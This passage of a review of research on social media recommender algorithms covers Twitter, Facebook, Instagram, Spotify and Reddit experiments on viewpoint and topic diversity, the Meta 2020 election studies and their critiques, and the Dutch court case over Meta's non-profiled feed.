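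To measure variety, researchers need to know the politics of the person looking at the feed. A later study, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, grouped its participants by political leaning. For its 51 far-left participants, ranking amplified tweets from the far-left accounts they followed by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 42.6). The estimate for right-leaning accounts was −11.2%, but the true effect could be zero (interval −32.8 to 12.4). This suggests some narrowing of viewpoint, but 51 people are too few for a firm conclusion.

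Huszár and colleagues think their figures probably understate the effect of ranking, because users with chronological feeds also saw what people with ranked feeds had chosen to retweet. Twitter had also used the differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the ranked feed kept changing during the experiment. The cause of the tilt to the right is unknown. When Twitter announced the results, it said that explaining the tilt was much harder than identifying it. Right-wing politicians may simply write tweets that more people respond to. The experiment did not test whether the ranked feed changed anyone's opinions, a question researchers took up on X in 2023.

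### Offering Facebook users the other side's news

Without control over Facebook's ranking, an outside researcher could still change what users subscribed to and see what the algorithm did with the new subscriptions. For *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) recruited 37,494 American adults through Facebook ads in early 2018. At the end of a survey, Levy offered a random third of them subscriptions to four liberal outlets, usually HuffPost, MSNBC, the *New York Times* and *Slate*, and another third subscriptions to four conservative outlets, usually Fox News, the *National Review*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Times*. The rest got no offer.

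Participants subscribed by clicking Facebook's ordinary "Like Page" button and were not paid to do so. About half of those offered outlets subscribed to at least one. Levy then reclassified the offers by whether the outlets matched the participant's politics. Among people offered like-minded outlets, 59% subscribed, compared with 48% of those offered cross-cutting outlets, which is a high rate for news from the other side.

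A browser extension recorded what 1,835 of the participants saw in their feeds and which news sites they visited. It worked only on computers, so it missed whatever they read on their phones. Over two weeks, offering participants like-minded outlets added an average of 64 posts from those outlets to their feeds, and offering cross-cutting outlets added 31. People without an offer saw 2,335 posts in total, so even the larger increase was a small part of the feed.

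Visits to the websites of the cross-cutting outlets rose by 79%, or 1.34 visits, from a base of 1.70 in two weeks. Visits to the like-minded outlets' sites rose by 21%, but this was a larger absolute increase of 2.72 visits, from a base of 13.21. Participants didn't make up for the change by reading less news of the same slant elsewhere. The average slant of the news sites visited by the liberal-offer and conservative-offer groups differed by 14% of the normal gap between liberals and conservatives. The effect weakened over time but was still there after twelve weeks.

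These results complicate the claim that individual choice is the main limit on exposure to opposing views. Participants could have subscribed to any of these outlets before the experiment, but few had. Many subscribed when offered the chance, and then read some of the articles that appeared in their feeds. Their earlier reading habits seem to have reflected what was easy to find as well as what they preferred.

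Levy also compared friends with subscriptions as routes to news, using only participants who had received no offer. The comparison used an isolation index, which is the share of conservatives in the audiences of the sites that conservatives visit, minus the same share for the sites that liberals visit. It is zero if both groups visit the same sites. News sites that people reached through friends' posts were only slightly more divided by politics than those they reached without Facebook (0.18 versus 0.14). Sites they reached through posts from Pages they followed, including outlets they subscribed to, were far more divided (0.43). The comparison is observational, and Facebook's ranking influenced which posts people saw from both friends and Pages.

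### Dividing the gap between the algorithm and the user

Why did people with a like-minded offer see about twice as many extra posts? Levy treated the number of posts a person sees from the offered outlets as a product of three factors:

E = S × A × U

S is the number of offered outlets the person subscribed to, A is the share of the feed that each subscription supplies, and U is the total number of posts the person sees. Users determine S by subscribing and U by how much they scroll, and Levy attributes A to the algorithm. The calculation starts with the group offered cross-cutting outlets and raises one factor at a time to the like-minded group's level. The figures in the first three columns below are invented, but they nearly reproduce Levy's results.

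| | Cross-cutting offer | Like-minded offer | Extra posts if only this factor rises | Levy's estimate of its share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions (S) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 27.4% |
| Share of feed per subscription (A) | 1.00% | 1.48% | 14.4 | 39.7% |
| Total posts seen (U) | 2,000 | 2,240 | 3.6 | 10.1% |
| Combinations | | | 8.3 | 22.8% |
| Posts from offered outlets (E) | 30.0 | 66.3 | 36.3 | 100% |

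The combinations are posts that appear only when several factors increase together. For example, each extra subscription adds more posts if the algorithm also gives each subscription a larger share of the feed.

The algorithm was the largest factor, at 39.7%, but users' two choices together accounted for nearly as much, at 37.5%. These shares depend on the starting point. If the table started from the like-minded group and lowered one factor at a time, the algorithm would still be the largest of the three factors, but it would account for 59% of the gap in this example, because the overlaps would then count towards every factor. The effect of U is the least certain, as it was significant only at the 10% level.

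Levy does not claim that Facebook deliberately ranked posts by whether they matched a user's politics. As in the 2015 study, some of the effect attributed to the algorithm started with users' own habits. The effect grew slightly over time, as one would expect if the algorithm were learning from those habits, but the experiment cannot show how much of the 39.7% the habits explain.

The algorithm appears to reduce cross-cutting news far more here than in the 2015 study of friends' links, in which ranking made a cross-cutting story only 5% to 8% less likely to appear. In the example above, a cross-cutting subscription supplies about a third fewer posts than a like-minded one. Both findings can be right because Bakshy and colleagues studied news from friends, while Levy studied new subscriptions to news outlets, many of which people would not have taken up on their own.

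Participants without an offer saw posts that were no more like-minded than the outlets they already subscribed to, which supports this reading. Levy suggests that people who seek out an opposing outlet on their own are usually interested in it, so the algorithm is less likely to hide its posts. If so, ranking filters most when someone tries a source outside their habits, which is also when filtering most reduces variety. But a fairer algorithm would do little for someone who subscribes only to one side, and Levy concludes that platforms may also need to encourage people to subscribe more widely.

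### Attitudes two months later

About two months after the offers, 17,635 of the participants completed another survey. Levy used it to measure affective polarization, which is how much more negatively people feel about the opposing party than about their own. Levy's index combined five sets of questions, including a "feeling thermometer" on which people rate each party from 0 to 100.

Affective polarization was 0.03 standard deviations lower among people offered cross-cutting news subscriptions than among those offered like-minded ones. For those who subscribed, the estimate was 0.06. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 0.58 degrees for everyone with an offer and 0.96 for subscribers. The intervention was minor, and its effects were small compared with the growth in that gap over the twenty years to 2016, which was between 3.83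 and 10.52 degrees in American surveys, depending on the sample.

The estimated effect on political opinions, measured by an index of twenty questions about current issues and politicians, was 0.005 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Levy attributes the lack of change to people learning some of the other side's reasons without finding them persuasive. Consistent with this, the largest change in the detailed results was in whether participants found it difficult to see things from each party's point of view.

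Levy also estimated what would happen if everyone's feed changed. If Facebook had shown people equal amounts of like-minded and cross-cutting news, the thermometer gap would have narrowed by 3.94 degrees, but few people read such a balanced mix anywhere. If the feed had only matched the mix of news they read outside Facebook, the gap would have narrowed by 0.24 to 0.62 degrees. This second, small estimate is the better guide to what Facebook added to people's existing habits. Both are rough calculations that ignore how people might react to a new feed, for example by leaving for another platform.

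More than half of the original participants did not take the second survey, and people without an offer were slightly more likely to take it than people with one (49% against 46%). Levy therefore relied mainly on comparing the two groups with offers, whose response rates were the same.

### Narrower listeners, more varied audiences on Spotify

Spotify's experiment was about topics, and its recommendations did not involve friends. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues studied 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on Spotify. For two weeks in spring 2019, each subscriber had a shelf labelled "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. For one random group, an algorithm filled the shelf with ten podcasts chosen to suit the person's music listening and demographic profile. The other group saw the ten podcasts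 most popular with people of the same gender, age group and country.

Personalisation raised the average number of podcast streams per user by 28.90%. The whole increase came from more people trying podcasts, since those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly fewer.

The researchers measured variety within each listener by the Shannon entropy of the listener's streams over Spotify's 13 podcast categories, such as comedy, sport and true crime. For variety across listeners, they measured how far each person's mix of categories lay from the average mix:

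spread = average over listeners of [1 − cos(Γⱼ, Γ̄)]²

Γⱼ is the list of each category's share of listener j's streams, and Γ̄ is the average of these lists. The cosine is 1 if a listener's mix has the same proportions as the average, and 0 if the two have no category in common.

Suppose that with the popular list, four listeners all divide their time equally between comedy and true crime. Each has an entropy of 0.693, and the spread is 0 because their mixes are identical. With personalised lists, one listener hears only comedy, another only true crime, another only sport and another only news. Each now has an entropy of 0. The average mix is a quarter of each category, the cosine between it and each listener's mix is 0.5, and the spread is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. Each listener hears one category instead of two, while the group covers four instead of two.

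Spotify's real listeners changed in the same directions, but much less. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, entropy was 11.51% lower with personalised recommendations. The spread across listeners was 5.96% higher, at 0.753 compared with 0.710.

The fall in entropy is harder to interpret because personalisation also changed who was listening. It raised the number of people who streamed at least one podcast by 36.33%, and these new listeners may have had different tastes. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened under either list, and found that their entropy fell by 11.29%. But across everyone in the experiment, personalisation raised average entropy by 21.16%, because people who stream nothing have an entropy of 0 and the algorithm led many of them to start listening.

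Part of the fall in entropy may also come from how podcasts are tagged. The people who listened because of personalisation streamed about 1.5 podcasts on average. Someone who streams a single podcast has an entropy above 0 only if its makers gave it more than one category tag, and about two thirds of podcasts have just one. If the algorithm favoured podcasts with fewer tags, entropy would fall for a reason that has little to do with narrower taste. The researchers say they can't tell how much of the fall this explains.

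Most of the change came from the home screen, where listeners' entropy was 17.70% lower. For streams from other parts of the app, such as search, it was 3.31% lower. After the experiment ended, the effects shrank quickly and some vanished. This counts against the stronger version of the filter-bubble theory, in which an algorithm permanently narrows what people want, although two weeks is a short time to form a habit.

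Results also differ between settings. Holtz and colleagues point to an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2019) in which a recommender kept the variety of each person's choices the same or raised it slightly, but reduced variety across people. That study counted the products people chose, while the Spotify study counted categories.

Pariser's worry about the individual's feed concerns the variety within each listener's podcasts. By Sunstein's standard of shared experiences, a greater spread across listeners is also a loss, since people who hear different podcasts have less to talk about with each other. The popular list did better by both standards, but it got fewer people to listen.

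### An unpersonalised news tab on Reddit

In June 2018 Reddit, a platform of topic-based discussion forums, added a News tab to its iPhone app but not to its Android app. The tab showed all users the same feed of popular posts from a fixed list of news forums. To estimate its effect, *News Feeds and User Engagement* (Moehring, 2022) compared the change in iPhone users' behaviour with the change in Android users' behaviour over the same period. This design is weaker than random assignment because it assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the tab. Their trends before the launch were mostly similar.

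iPhone users' posts became more varied in both topic and viewpoint. Their entropy rose by 12.0% across eight categories of news and by 8.2% across five bands of publishers from strongly left to strongly right. Both gains are modest, at 3.8% and 7.7% of the largest increase possible given how much people posted. Comments on articles from strongly left and moderate publishers increased most, and the increase for right-leaning publishers was not statistically significant.

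The tab was added to Reddit's existing feeds, so the study does not show that popularity ranking gives more variety than a personalised feed. Moehring also had data only on what people posted, not on what they read. The tab made people 3.5% more likely to post in a news forum in a given month, so some of the rise in entropy may reflect people posting more, as with the new listeners on Spotify.

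## Facebook and Instagram, 2020: ranking switched off

Twitter's chronological control group showed which parties gained reach from ranking, but not how mixed each person's feed was. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) measured that mix on Facebook during the 2020 American election by switching ranking off for thousands of volunteers. They found, in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, that ranking gave people more content from both political sides and less from sources in the middle.

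The experiment was part of a partnership between Meta and 17 outside academics, which also produced the study of like-minded sources by Nyhan and colleagues. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons and could not censor findings, and the lead academics had the final say over the writing, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Michael Wagner, the professor who monitored the project, called the studies rigorous. But he also said that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence, as Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

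### The volunteers and their feeds

In August 2020 Meta put survey invitations at the top of American adults' feeds. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users joined this experiment. From 24 September to 23 December, a random group on each platform saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the normal ranked feed. Participants answered surveys before, during and after the election, and let the researchers track their activity on the platforms and elsewhere online.

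People who accept such an invitation are not typical users, so the researchers weighted participants by predicted ideology, number of friends, political Pages followed and days active to make the averages better represent American users.

In 2020 Facebook's feed still consisted mainly of posts from friends, groups and Pages, with few recommended posts from strangers. Switching ranking off therefore mainly changed the order of those posts, which makes this a cleaner test of ranking than the same experiment would be today.

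### Less time and more politics

Participants with the ranked Facebook feed spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average American monthly user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*. Turning ranking off therefore cut time on Facebook by about a fifth (1.37 / 1.73 = 0.79). Participants with the chronological feed also liked, commented and reshared less, and some spent more time on other platforms. Iyer reports 2.19 extra hours on TikTok and 5.63 on YouTube over the whole study.

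The chronological feed also changed what they saw.

| Type of content | Share of ranked feed, Facebook | Change when chronological | Share of ranked feed, Instagram | Change when chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

The changes are relative to the ranked feed, so the 68.8% increase means that untrustworthy sources rose from 2.6% of the Facebook feed to about 4.4%. Political content rose by about two percentage points.

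Pariser had worried that algorithms would rank popular material above important public matters. The political figures give this some support, since ranking slightly reduced the political content in people's feeds. But politics is one topic, and the researchers did not measure how evenly feeds were spread over all topics, so the experiment provides little evidence about topic variety in the sense of Shannon entropy.

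### More from both sides and less from the middle

To measure variety of viewpoint, the team used the same classes of source as Nyhan and colleagues. The like-minded and cross-cutting figures below are from the paper, as quoted by Iyer. The last row is 100% minus those two figures and consists mostly of neutral sources, such as moderate friends and Pages with mixed audiences.

| Source of Facebook content | Ranked feed | Chronological feed | Ranked ÷ chronological |
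|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 48.1% | 1.12 |
| Cross-cutting | 20.7% | 18.7% | 1.11 |
| Neutral and other | 25.6% | 33.2% | 0.77 |

Ranking raised the like-minded share of the feed by 5.6 points and the cross-cutting share by 2 points. In proportion, the two increases were almost the same, so the balance between the two sides hardly changed. Among content from sources with a clear political side, 72% was like-minded with either feed. Ranking therefore favoured sources with a political side over sources without one, but it did not favour the user's own side over the other. Either increase is misleading when read alone, because the first suggests a filter bubble and the second suggests the opposite.

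These figures are shares of a feed, and people with the chronological feed spent less time scrolling. If they saw proportionally fewer posts, someone who would have seen 1,000 posts with ranking saw about 790 without it. Cross-cutting posts would then fall from 207 to 148 and like-minded posts from 537 to 381, while neutral and other posts would stay at about 260. This estimate is rough because people may scroll faster through a feed that interests them less, but it suggests that the chronological feed also reduced the number of cross-cutting posts people saw.

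The experiment did not test why ranking has this effect. One likely reason is that the chronological feed favours accounts that post often. A neighbourhood buy-and-sell group or a recipe Page may post ten times a day to people of all political leanings, and a ranking model moves most of those posts down if it predicts that users will scroll past them. In the interview *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* (Grossmann, 2023), Guess said that groups took up more of the chronological Facebook feed relative to friends, which fits this explanation. Friends with a clear political leaning may also post things that draw more reactions, including angry ones.

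For political posts alone, the pattern partly reverses. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Solomon Messing, a co-author of the 2015 Facebook study, points to the supplement to the 2020 study, where ranking reduced people's exposure to political content from like-minded sources and to political news from partisan sources. This is not surprising, because ranking showed people less politics in general. The supplement gives no matching figure for political posts from cross-cutting sources, so it is unclear whether ranking made the political content people saw more or less balanced.

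### No measurable change in attitudes

The chronological feed had no statistically significant effect on affective polarization, issue polarization, political knowledge, or whether people said they had voted, even though most participants would have had reason to notice that their feed had changed.

Cunningham (2023) calculates that the 95% confidence interval for affective polarization was about ±0.03 standard deviations, and that participants answered the relevant questions after an average of about six weeks rather than three months. Levy's news subscriptions produced a difference of 0.03, so an effect of that size could easily have gone undetected here.

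Cunningham argues that small effects in such an experiment are compatible with large effects of social media on a whole country. The experiment changed each participant's feed but not the feeds of their friends and family, it lasted weeks rather than years, and Facebook had already cut back partisan content before it began. By Cunningham's rough estimate, the total effect could be 10 or 20 times the measured one. An undetected effect of 0.03 standard deviations would then become 0.3 to 0.6, compared with a rise in American affective polarization of about 1.1 over forty years. The multiplier is a guess, and Cunningham doubts that social media is the main cause of the rise. Polarization had been growing for twenty years before social media existed, it grew a lot among people without internet access, and other countries show no consistent rise.

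Another reason for caution, Guess told Grossmann, is that the chronological feed changed many things at once. It showed participants more political and untrustworthy content and less incivility, and they spent less time on the platform. Some of these changes could have cancelled each other out. Also, as in Twitter's experiment, the participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which influenced what those friends shared.

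### Segregation by website and by article

A second paper from the same partnership, *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023), appeared to reach a different conclusion about ranking. This observational study tracked links to political news among 208 million American users whose politics Facebook could estimate, from September 2020 to the start of February 2021. For each link, the researchers compared three audiences: the people who could have seen it because a friend, group or Page of theirs had posted it; the people who saw it; and the people who clicked on it, reacted to it or shared it. This is the 2015 study's approach on a much larger scale, with groups and Pages included.

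González-Bailón and colleagues measured segregation with nearly the same isolation index that Levy used, but applied it to links. The index is the conservative share of the audience for links that conservatives saw, minus the conservative share of the audience for links that liberals saw. It reaches 1 if the two sides have no links in common. When links were grouped by website, segregation was about 0.35 among the people who saw them. The researchers concluded that segregation is higher among people who see links than among those who could have seen them, and higher still among those who engage with them. *Science* published the papers in an issue with "Wired to Split" on the cover.

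Messing (2023) objected in a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, that the increase disappears when each article is counted separately. Across the whole sample, the paper's own article-level figures show no meaningful difference before and after ranking.

An invented example shows how this can happen. There are equal numbers of liberals and conservatives. Each liberal could see ten links to a liberal news site and ten to liberal YouTube videos, and each conservative could see ten links to a conservative news site and ten to conservative YouTube videos. Ranking then drops half of everyone's YouTube links.

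| | Could have seen | Did see after ranking |
|---|---|---|
| News-site links per person | 10 | 10 |
| YouTube links per person | 10 | 5 |
| Segregation by article | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Segregation by website | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Conservatives and liberals never see the same articles, either before or after ranking. YouTube still looks like common ground when links are counted by website, because half its audience is conservative. Before ranking, the links that conservatives could see have audiences that are on average 75% conservative, compared with 25% for the links that liberals could see, so the index, which is the difference between the two, is 0.50. After ranking, YouTube makes up a smaller part of the feed and the index rises to 0.67, although neither side has lost any articles from the other.

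Messing suggests that something like this happened on Facebook. Its ranking may have pushed down links to YouTube, Reddit or Twitter because some of those links were spam or misinformation, or because Facebook's own videos load faster. All three sites host material from both extremes.

Grouping by website can also make audiences look less segregated than they are. If ranking showed liberals only the liberal columnists in the *New York Times* and conservatives only the conservative ones, the newspaper's overall audience would still be mixed, and the website figures would not reflect the filtering. Counting by article is therefore the better method, and González-Bailón and colleagues warn that counting by website probably understates segregation.

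In their reply, published with the letter, González-Bailón and Lazer did not dispute the overall article-level result. They pointed out that, even by article, ranking increased segregation for links posted by friends and by Pages, and for links seen by people with a strong interest in politics. Ranking greatly reduced segregation for links posted in groups, which roughly cancelled out the increases. They also noted that polarization, a separate measure of how far audiences cluster at the political extremes, rose after ranking whichever way one counted.

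Messing is right about the feed as a whole, but the average hides opposite effects, as González-Bailón and Lazer argue. Ranking slightly narrowed the variety of friends' links, much as Messing and his co-authors had found in 2015, though these links were the least segregated to begin with. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, political news from Pages and groups was more segregated than news posted by individual users, presumably because people choose Pages for their politics more often than they choose friends for theirs.

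The effect also differed between liberals and conservatives. Messing reads the data as showing that ranking gave both groups more liberal content than their contacts had shared, so conservatives saw more from the other side and liberals saw less. He thinks the probable cause is the demotion of posts that broke or nearly broke Facebook's rules, which he expects to affect conservative content more.

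The published shares from the chronological-feed experiment show that ranking increased both like-minded and cross-cutting posts (from 18.7% to 20.7% for cross-cutting sources). This contradicts González-Bailón and Lazer's argument against the letter that ranking increased like-minded posts more than it decreased cross-cutting ones. They made a fair point that the experiment, with 23,000 users, was not designed to measure segregation across a platform of 208 million. But it compared ranking with a feed that people could actually have used, while the larger study, like the 2015 one, compared ranking with everything that a person's contacts had posted.

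### Emergency measures in the ranked feed

Meta changed the ranked feed during the three-month experiment. Around the election, it introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures to slow the spread of inflammatory posts and false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these measures. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the measures had made the ranked feed look better than it normally was.

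Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on how often users viewed news links, and rated the outlets with Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent rating service. The share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election on 3 November and stayed lower until early March 2021. Guess and colleagues had found that this share was 40.9% lower with the ranked feed than with the chronological one, which is equivalent to the 68.8% increase from ranked to chronological. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of that difference.

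If the measures cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% and did not affect the chronological feed, an ordinary ranked feed would have had 0.591 / 0.76 = 0.78 of the chronological feed's share. That is still 22% lower, a little over half of the reported gap. This is a generous estimate of the measures' influence, because the experiment had been running for almost six weeks before the election. Bagchi and colleagues also caution that the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and that a surge of election falsehoods could have affected the figures.

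The timing of Meta's emergency "break glass" measures is hard to settle because Meta has never published the full list. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of them, based on a leaked memo that Jackson helped write for the congressional committee on the January 6 attack. One demoted posts in proportion to how confident Facebook's software was that they were hate speech or incitement. Another demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud, and Meta dropped it on 30 November. A third demoted publishers with a low score for news quality. Meta ended several of the measures in late November or December, while the experiment was still running, and brought them back after 6 January, when the experiment was over.

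The objection affects some findings more than others. The ranked feed had more uncivil posts than the chronological one even though demoting hate speech would have made it more civil, so the normal difference was probably larger. The objection also probably matters little for the shares of like-minded and cross-cutting content. Untrustworthy sources made up only 2.6% of the ranked feed, and without a 24% cut they would have made up about 3.4%. Even if all the extra content had come from one side, it would have moved the like-minded share by less than a point, compared with the measured gap of 5.6 points. The measures on hate speech and groups might have had a larger effect, but nobody outside Meta can check.

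According to Jackson, Guess and colleagues stood by their process and results, and noted that they had cautioned against simpler readings such as Meta's. They had written in the paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Random assignment protects the comparison between the two groups, because both lived through the same weeks, but the emergency measures call into question whether the ranked feed of late 2020 represents the ranked feed of any other year. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later critique of the partnership, adds that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the measures, and that academics who rely on a platform's own classifiers make their findings harder to replicate. Facebook produced the scores that divided sources into like-minded and cross-cutting.

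In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger calls the experiment "already historical", noting that Instagram's feed became heavily algorithmic in the summer of 2021 under pressure from TikTok.

### The European right to a feed without profiling

While researchers argued over these results, the European Union gave users a legal right to switch profiling off. Under Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, that is, on predicting a user's interests from personal data. Article 27(3) requires platforms with several options to let users choose among them directly and easily. The law does not require a chronological feed, and a list of the most popular posts, the same for everyone, would seem to qualify. On Facebook and Instagram, however, the option has in practice been a feed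 with the newest posts first.

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, took Meta to court over how it offered a feed without profiling. It complained that Meta had hidden the option behind a logo, and that people who chose it lost direct access to features such as private messages (Bits of Freedom, 2025). The app also went back to the profiled feed whenever the user closed it or moved to another section.

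On 2 October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam ruled against Meta. According to Golunova (2025), *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*, the court found that making people choose again each time wears them down and infringes their autonomy, and is therefore a "dark pattern", a manipulative design that Article 25 prohibits. The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent for Dutch users or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

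Dutch voters were due to elect a parliament on 29 October, and Bits of Freedom had wanted the change in place by then. Meta said that it would need at least six to twelve months and that any order should lapse after the election. It then asked for more time, and EDRi's *Judge grants Meta limited postponement in Bits of Freedom lawsuit* (2025) reports that the appeal court moved the deadline to 31 December. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, although about 4% of users did not get them until at least mid-March (Fabbri, *Ineffective by design*, 2026). In March the appeal court upheld the ruling and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta has since gone to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will consider only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. If Meta wins, Dutch users may get back the version that the rest of the EU has. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan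 jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reports that its staff have used Meta's apps more in recent months than ever before, to check whether the company had complied.

The 2020 experiment is the best available evidence on how a chronological feed affects its users. They would probably spend less time on the app, which helps explain why Meta might prefer them not to find the option. They would see more from neutral sources, a smaller share from both political sides, and more from untrustworthy outlets unless Meta filtered these some other way. Their political attitudes would probably not change much within a few months. These figures give little support for backing the rule on the grounds that a chronological feed would show people more opposing views.

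Two differences limit the comparison. Switching off ranking today also removes recommended posts from strangers, which barely featured in 2020. The law also leaves the choice to users, so those who switch may differ from the people the experiment assigned to do so.

The court held that freedom to choose a recommender system is fundamental to the freedom to gather information, particularly before an election. That argument does not depend on which feed is more mixed. Fabbri leaves open whether people will use the option now that they can keep it. In August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research on topics including how often users switch to a feed without profiling.

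## Facebook, 2016 to 2020: changing what comes from friends

Facebook tried twice before 2020 to give friends more weight in the feed. In June 2016 it began to favour posts from friends and family over those from publishers. In January 2018 an update named "Meaningful Social Interactions" favoured posts likely to start conversations and ranked posts from Pages lower. The evidence on these updates is much weaker than the evidence from two experiments that Meta and outside academics ran together in 2020. One removed reshares from people's feeds, and the other ranked everything from like-minded friends, Pages and groups lower.

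### Before and after the friends-first updates

Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, asked 1,115 American users for lists of the public Pages and groups they followed. They sampled a tenth of the 251,220 entries and collected all the posts from those Pages and groups from 2012 to July 2023, about 193 million. They used a language model to classify the English and Spanish posts as political or non-political. With the sample weighted to resemble the American population, about 18% of the posts were political.

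To estimate what an update did, they fitted a statistical model to the period before it and used the model to forecast what would have happened without it. The forecast allows for trends, weekly and yearly cycles, and overall activity. The effect is the gap between what happened and the forecast:

effect = (total observed − total forecast) / total forecast

| Update | Political share of posts | Number of political posts |
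|---|---|---|
| June 2016, friends and family first | No significant change for two years, then up to +9.1% after four | +4.2% in the first year |
| January 2018, "Meaningful Social Interactions" | +15.5% in the first year, +22.1% by the fourth | Changed by less than 1% |
| Early 2021, less news and politics | No significant change | −0.4% to −0.6% |

After the 2018 update, the political share of posts rose while the number of political posts stayed almost the same, so there must have been fewer posts of other kinds. If 18 of every 100 posts would have been political without the update, a 15.5% increase brings that share to 20.8%. For 18 posts to make up 20.8% of the total, the total must fall to about 87, which means roughly 13 of the 82 non-political posts disappeared.

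Zaman and colleagues conclude that the update filtered dull non-political posts out of people's feeds, and that political posts remained because they provoke discussion. But they counted what Pages and groups published, whether or not anyone saw it. A more direct reading is that Pages published less non-political material, perhaps because fewer people were seeing it. The data also include no posts from friends, so they can't show whether feeds with more posts from friends were more varied.

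A before-and-after estimate also lacks a randomised experiment's control group, which lives through the same events as the treated group. It relies instead on a forecast, which can't anticipate events that had no precedent in the earlier data. In the 2016 result, the political share rises only after the second year, by which time Facebook had made the 2018 update, and the four-year window closes in June 2020, during a pandemic and a presidential campaign. The estimate for the 2016 update includes the effects of all these events. The first-year figure for 2018 is more believable because fewer other events had time to affect it, but even that year included the midterm elections. Moehring's Reddit study was less exposed to this problem because it could compare iPhone users with Android users over the same months.

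### Three months without reshares

According to George Washington University's *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), more than a quarter of the posts Facebook users saw were reshares. Some critics had proposed removing reshares to stop harmful posts from going viral, though most reshared posts never go viral. Northeastern University describes a related study of how posts spread around the 2020 election, which found that most content spread in one large burst, usually from a Page to its followers, followed by a few reshares. A typical reshare is therefore probably a friend passing on a Page's post, rather than the end of a long chain of reshares.

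*Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of removing reshares from Facebook feeds. Iyer reports that Facebook invited 14.6 million users to join the partnership's research and 1.3% agreed. About 23,000 of those who agreed were in this experiment, according to Princeton SPIA. For three months, a randomly chosen group saw no reshares from friends, Pages or groups, while the other participants kept the normal feed. Facebook's ranking stayed on for both groups.

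*First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) reports that removing reshares cut the proportion of political content by nearly 20%, political news by more than half, and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. The proportion of the feed that came from friends fell by 10 percentage points, while the proportion from groups rose by 8 and from Pages by 2. Participants clicked and reacted less, and clicked less on partisan news. They also spent about 5% less time on Facebook, but did not move significantly to other platforms.

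(Iyer gives a fall from 6.2% to 2.5% for untrustworthy sources. Those figures probably belong to political news, since untrustworthy sources made up only 2.6% of a normal feed to begin with.)

These changes allow a rough estimate of what reshares had been supplying. Suppose that exactly a quarter of posts were reshares and that the posts which replaced them resembled the rest of the feed. The part of any kind of content that came from reshares is then

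part from reshares = 1 − 0.75 × (1 − fall when reshares are removed)

For untrustworthy sources, this is 1 − 0.75 × 0.694, or about 48%.

| Kind of content | Fall when reshares are removed | Estimated part from reshares |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | | 25% |
| Political content | Nearly 20% | 40% |
| Untrustworthy sources | 30.6% | 48% |
| Political news | More than 50% | More than 62% |

The second assumption is doubtful, because posts from groups made up most of the shortfall, and they differ from friends' posts. But the estimate for political news fits Guess's statement, when the team announced its results, that most of the political news people see on Facebook comes from reshares. Guess added that trustworthy sources are more prevalent among reshares than untrustworthy ones, so removing reshares takes away reliable news as well as dubious news.

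Participants without reshares in their feeds knew less about recent news. The effect was clear within the sample but uncertain once the researchers weighted participants to represent all Facebook users. Weighting gives extra influence to the kinds of people who seldom accepted the invitation, and because the sample included few of them, the estimate became less precise. If the effect is real, participants did not fully make up for the missing news through television, websites or other apps. In the 2012 experiment on hidden links, friends also showed people things they mostly would not have found, or at least not have shared, on their own.

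The researchers found no significant effect on polarization, trust in the media, belief that the election was legitimate, support for political violence or the perceived accuracy of factual claims.

Meta's emergency measures made the autumn of 2020 an unusual time to measure reshares. *Beyond the share button* (Giglietto and Marino, 2026) compared how often people shared and saw 130,448 widely circulated links from 2017 to 2022. Links with strongly partisan audiences got fewer views for the same number of shares. This penalty doubled during the emergency measures, while the advantage of outlets with high journalistic standards grew sharply. Giglietto and Marino argue that closed circles of like-minded friends would have reduced views of partisan links by a steady amount, so these swings must come from Facebook's interventions. But the study was observational, and the swings could partly reflect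 a change in what people shared during a bitter election. If the interventions were the cause, reshares in an ordinary year spread more partisan material than they did in the experiment, and removing reshares would change the feed more.

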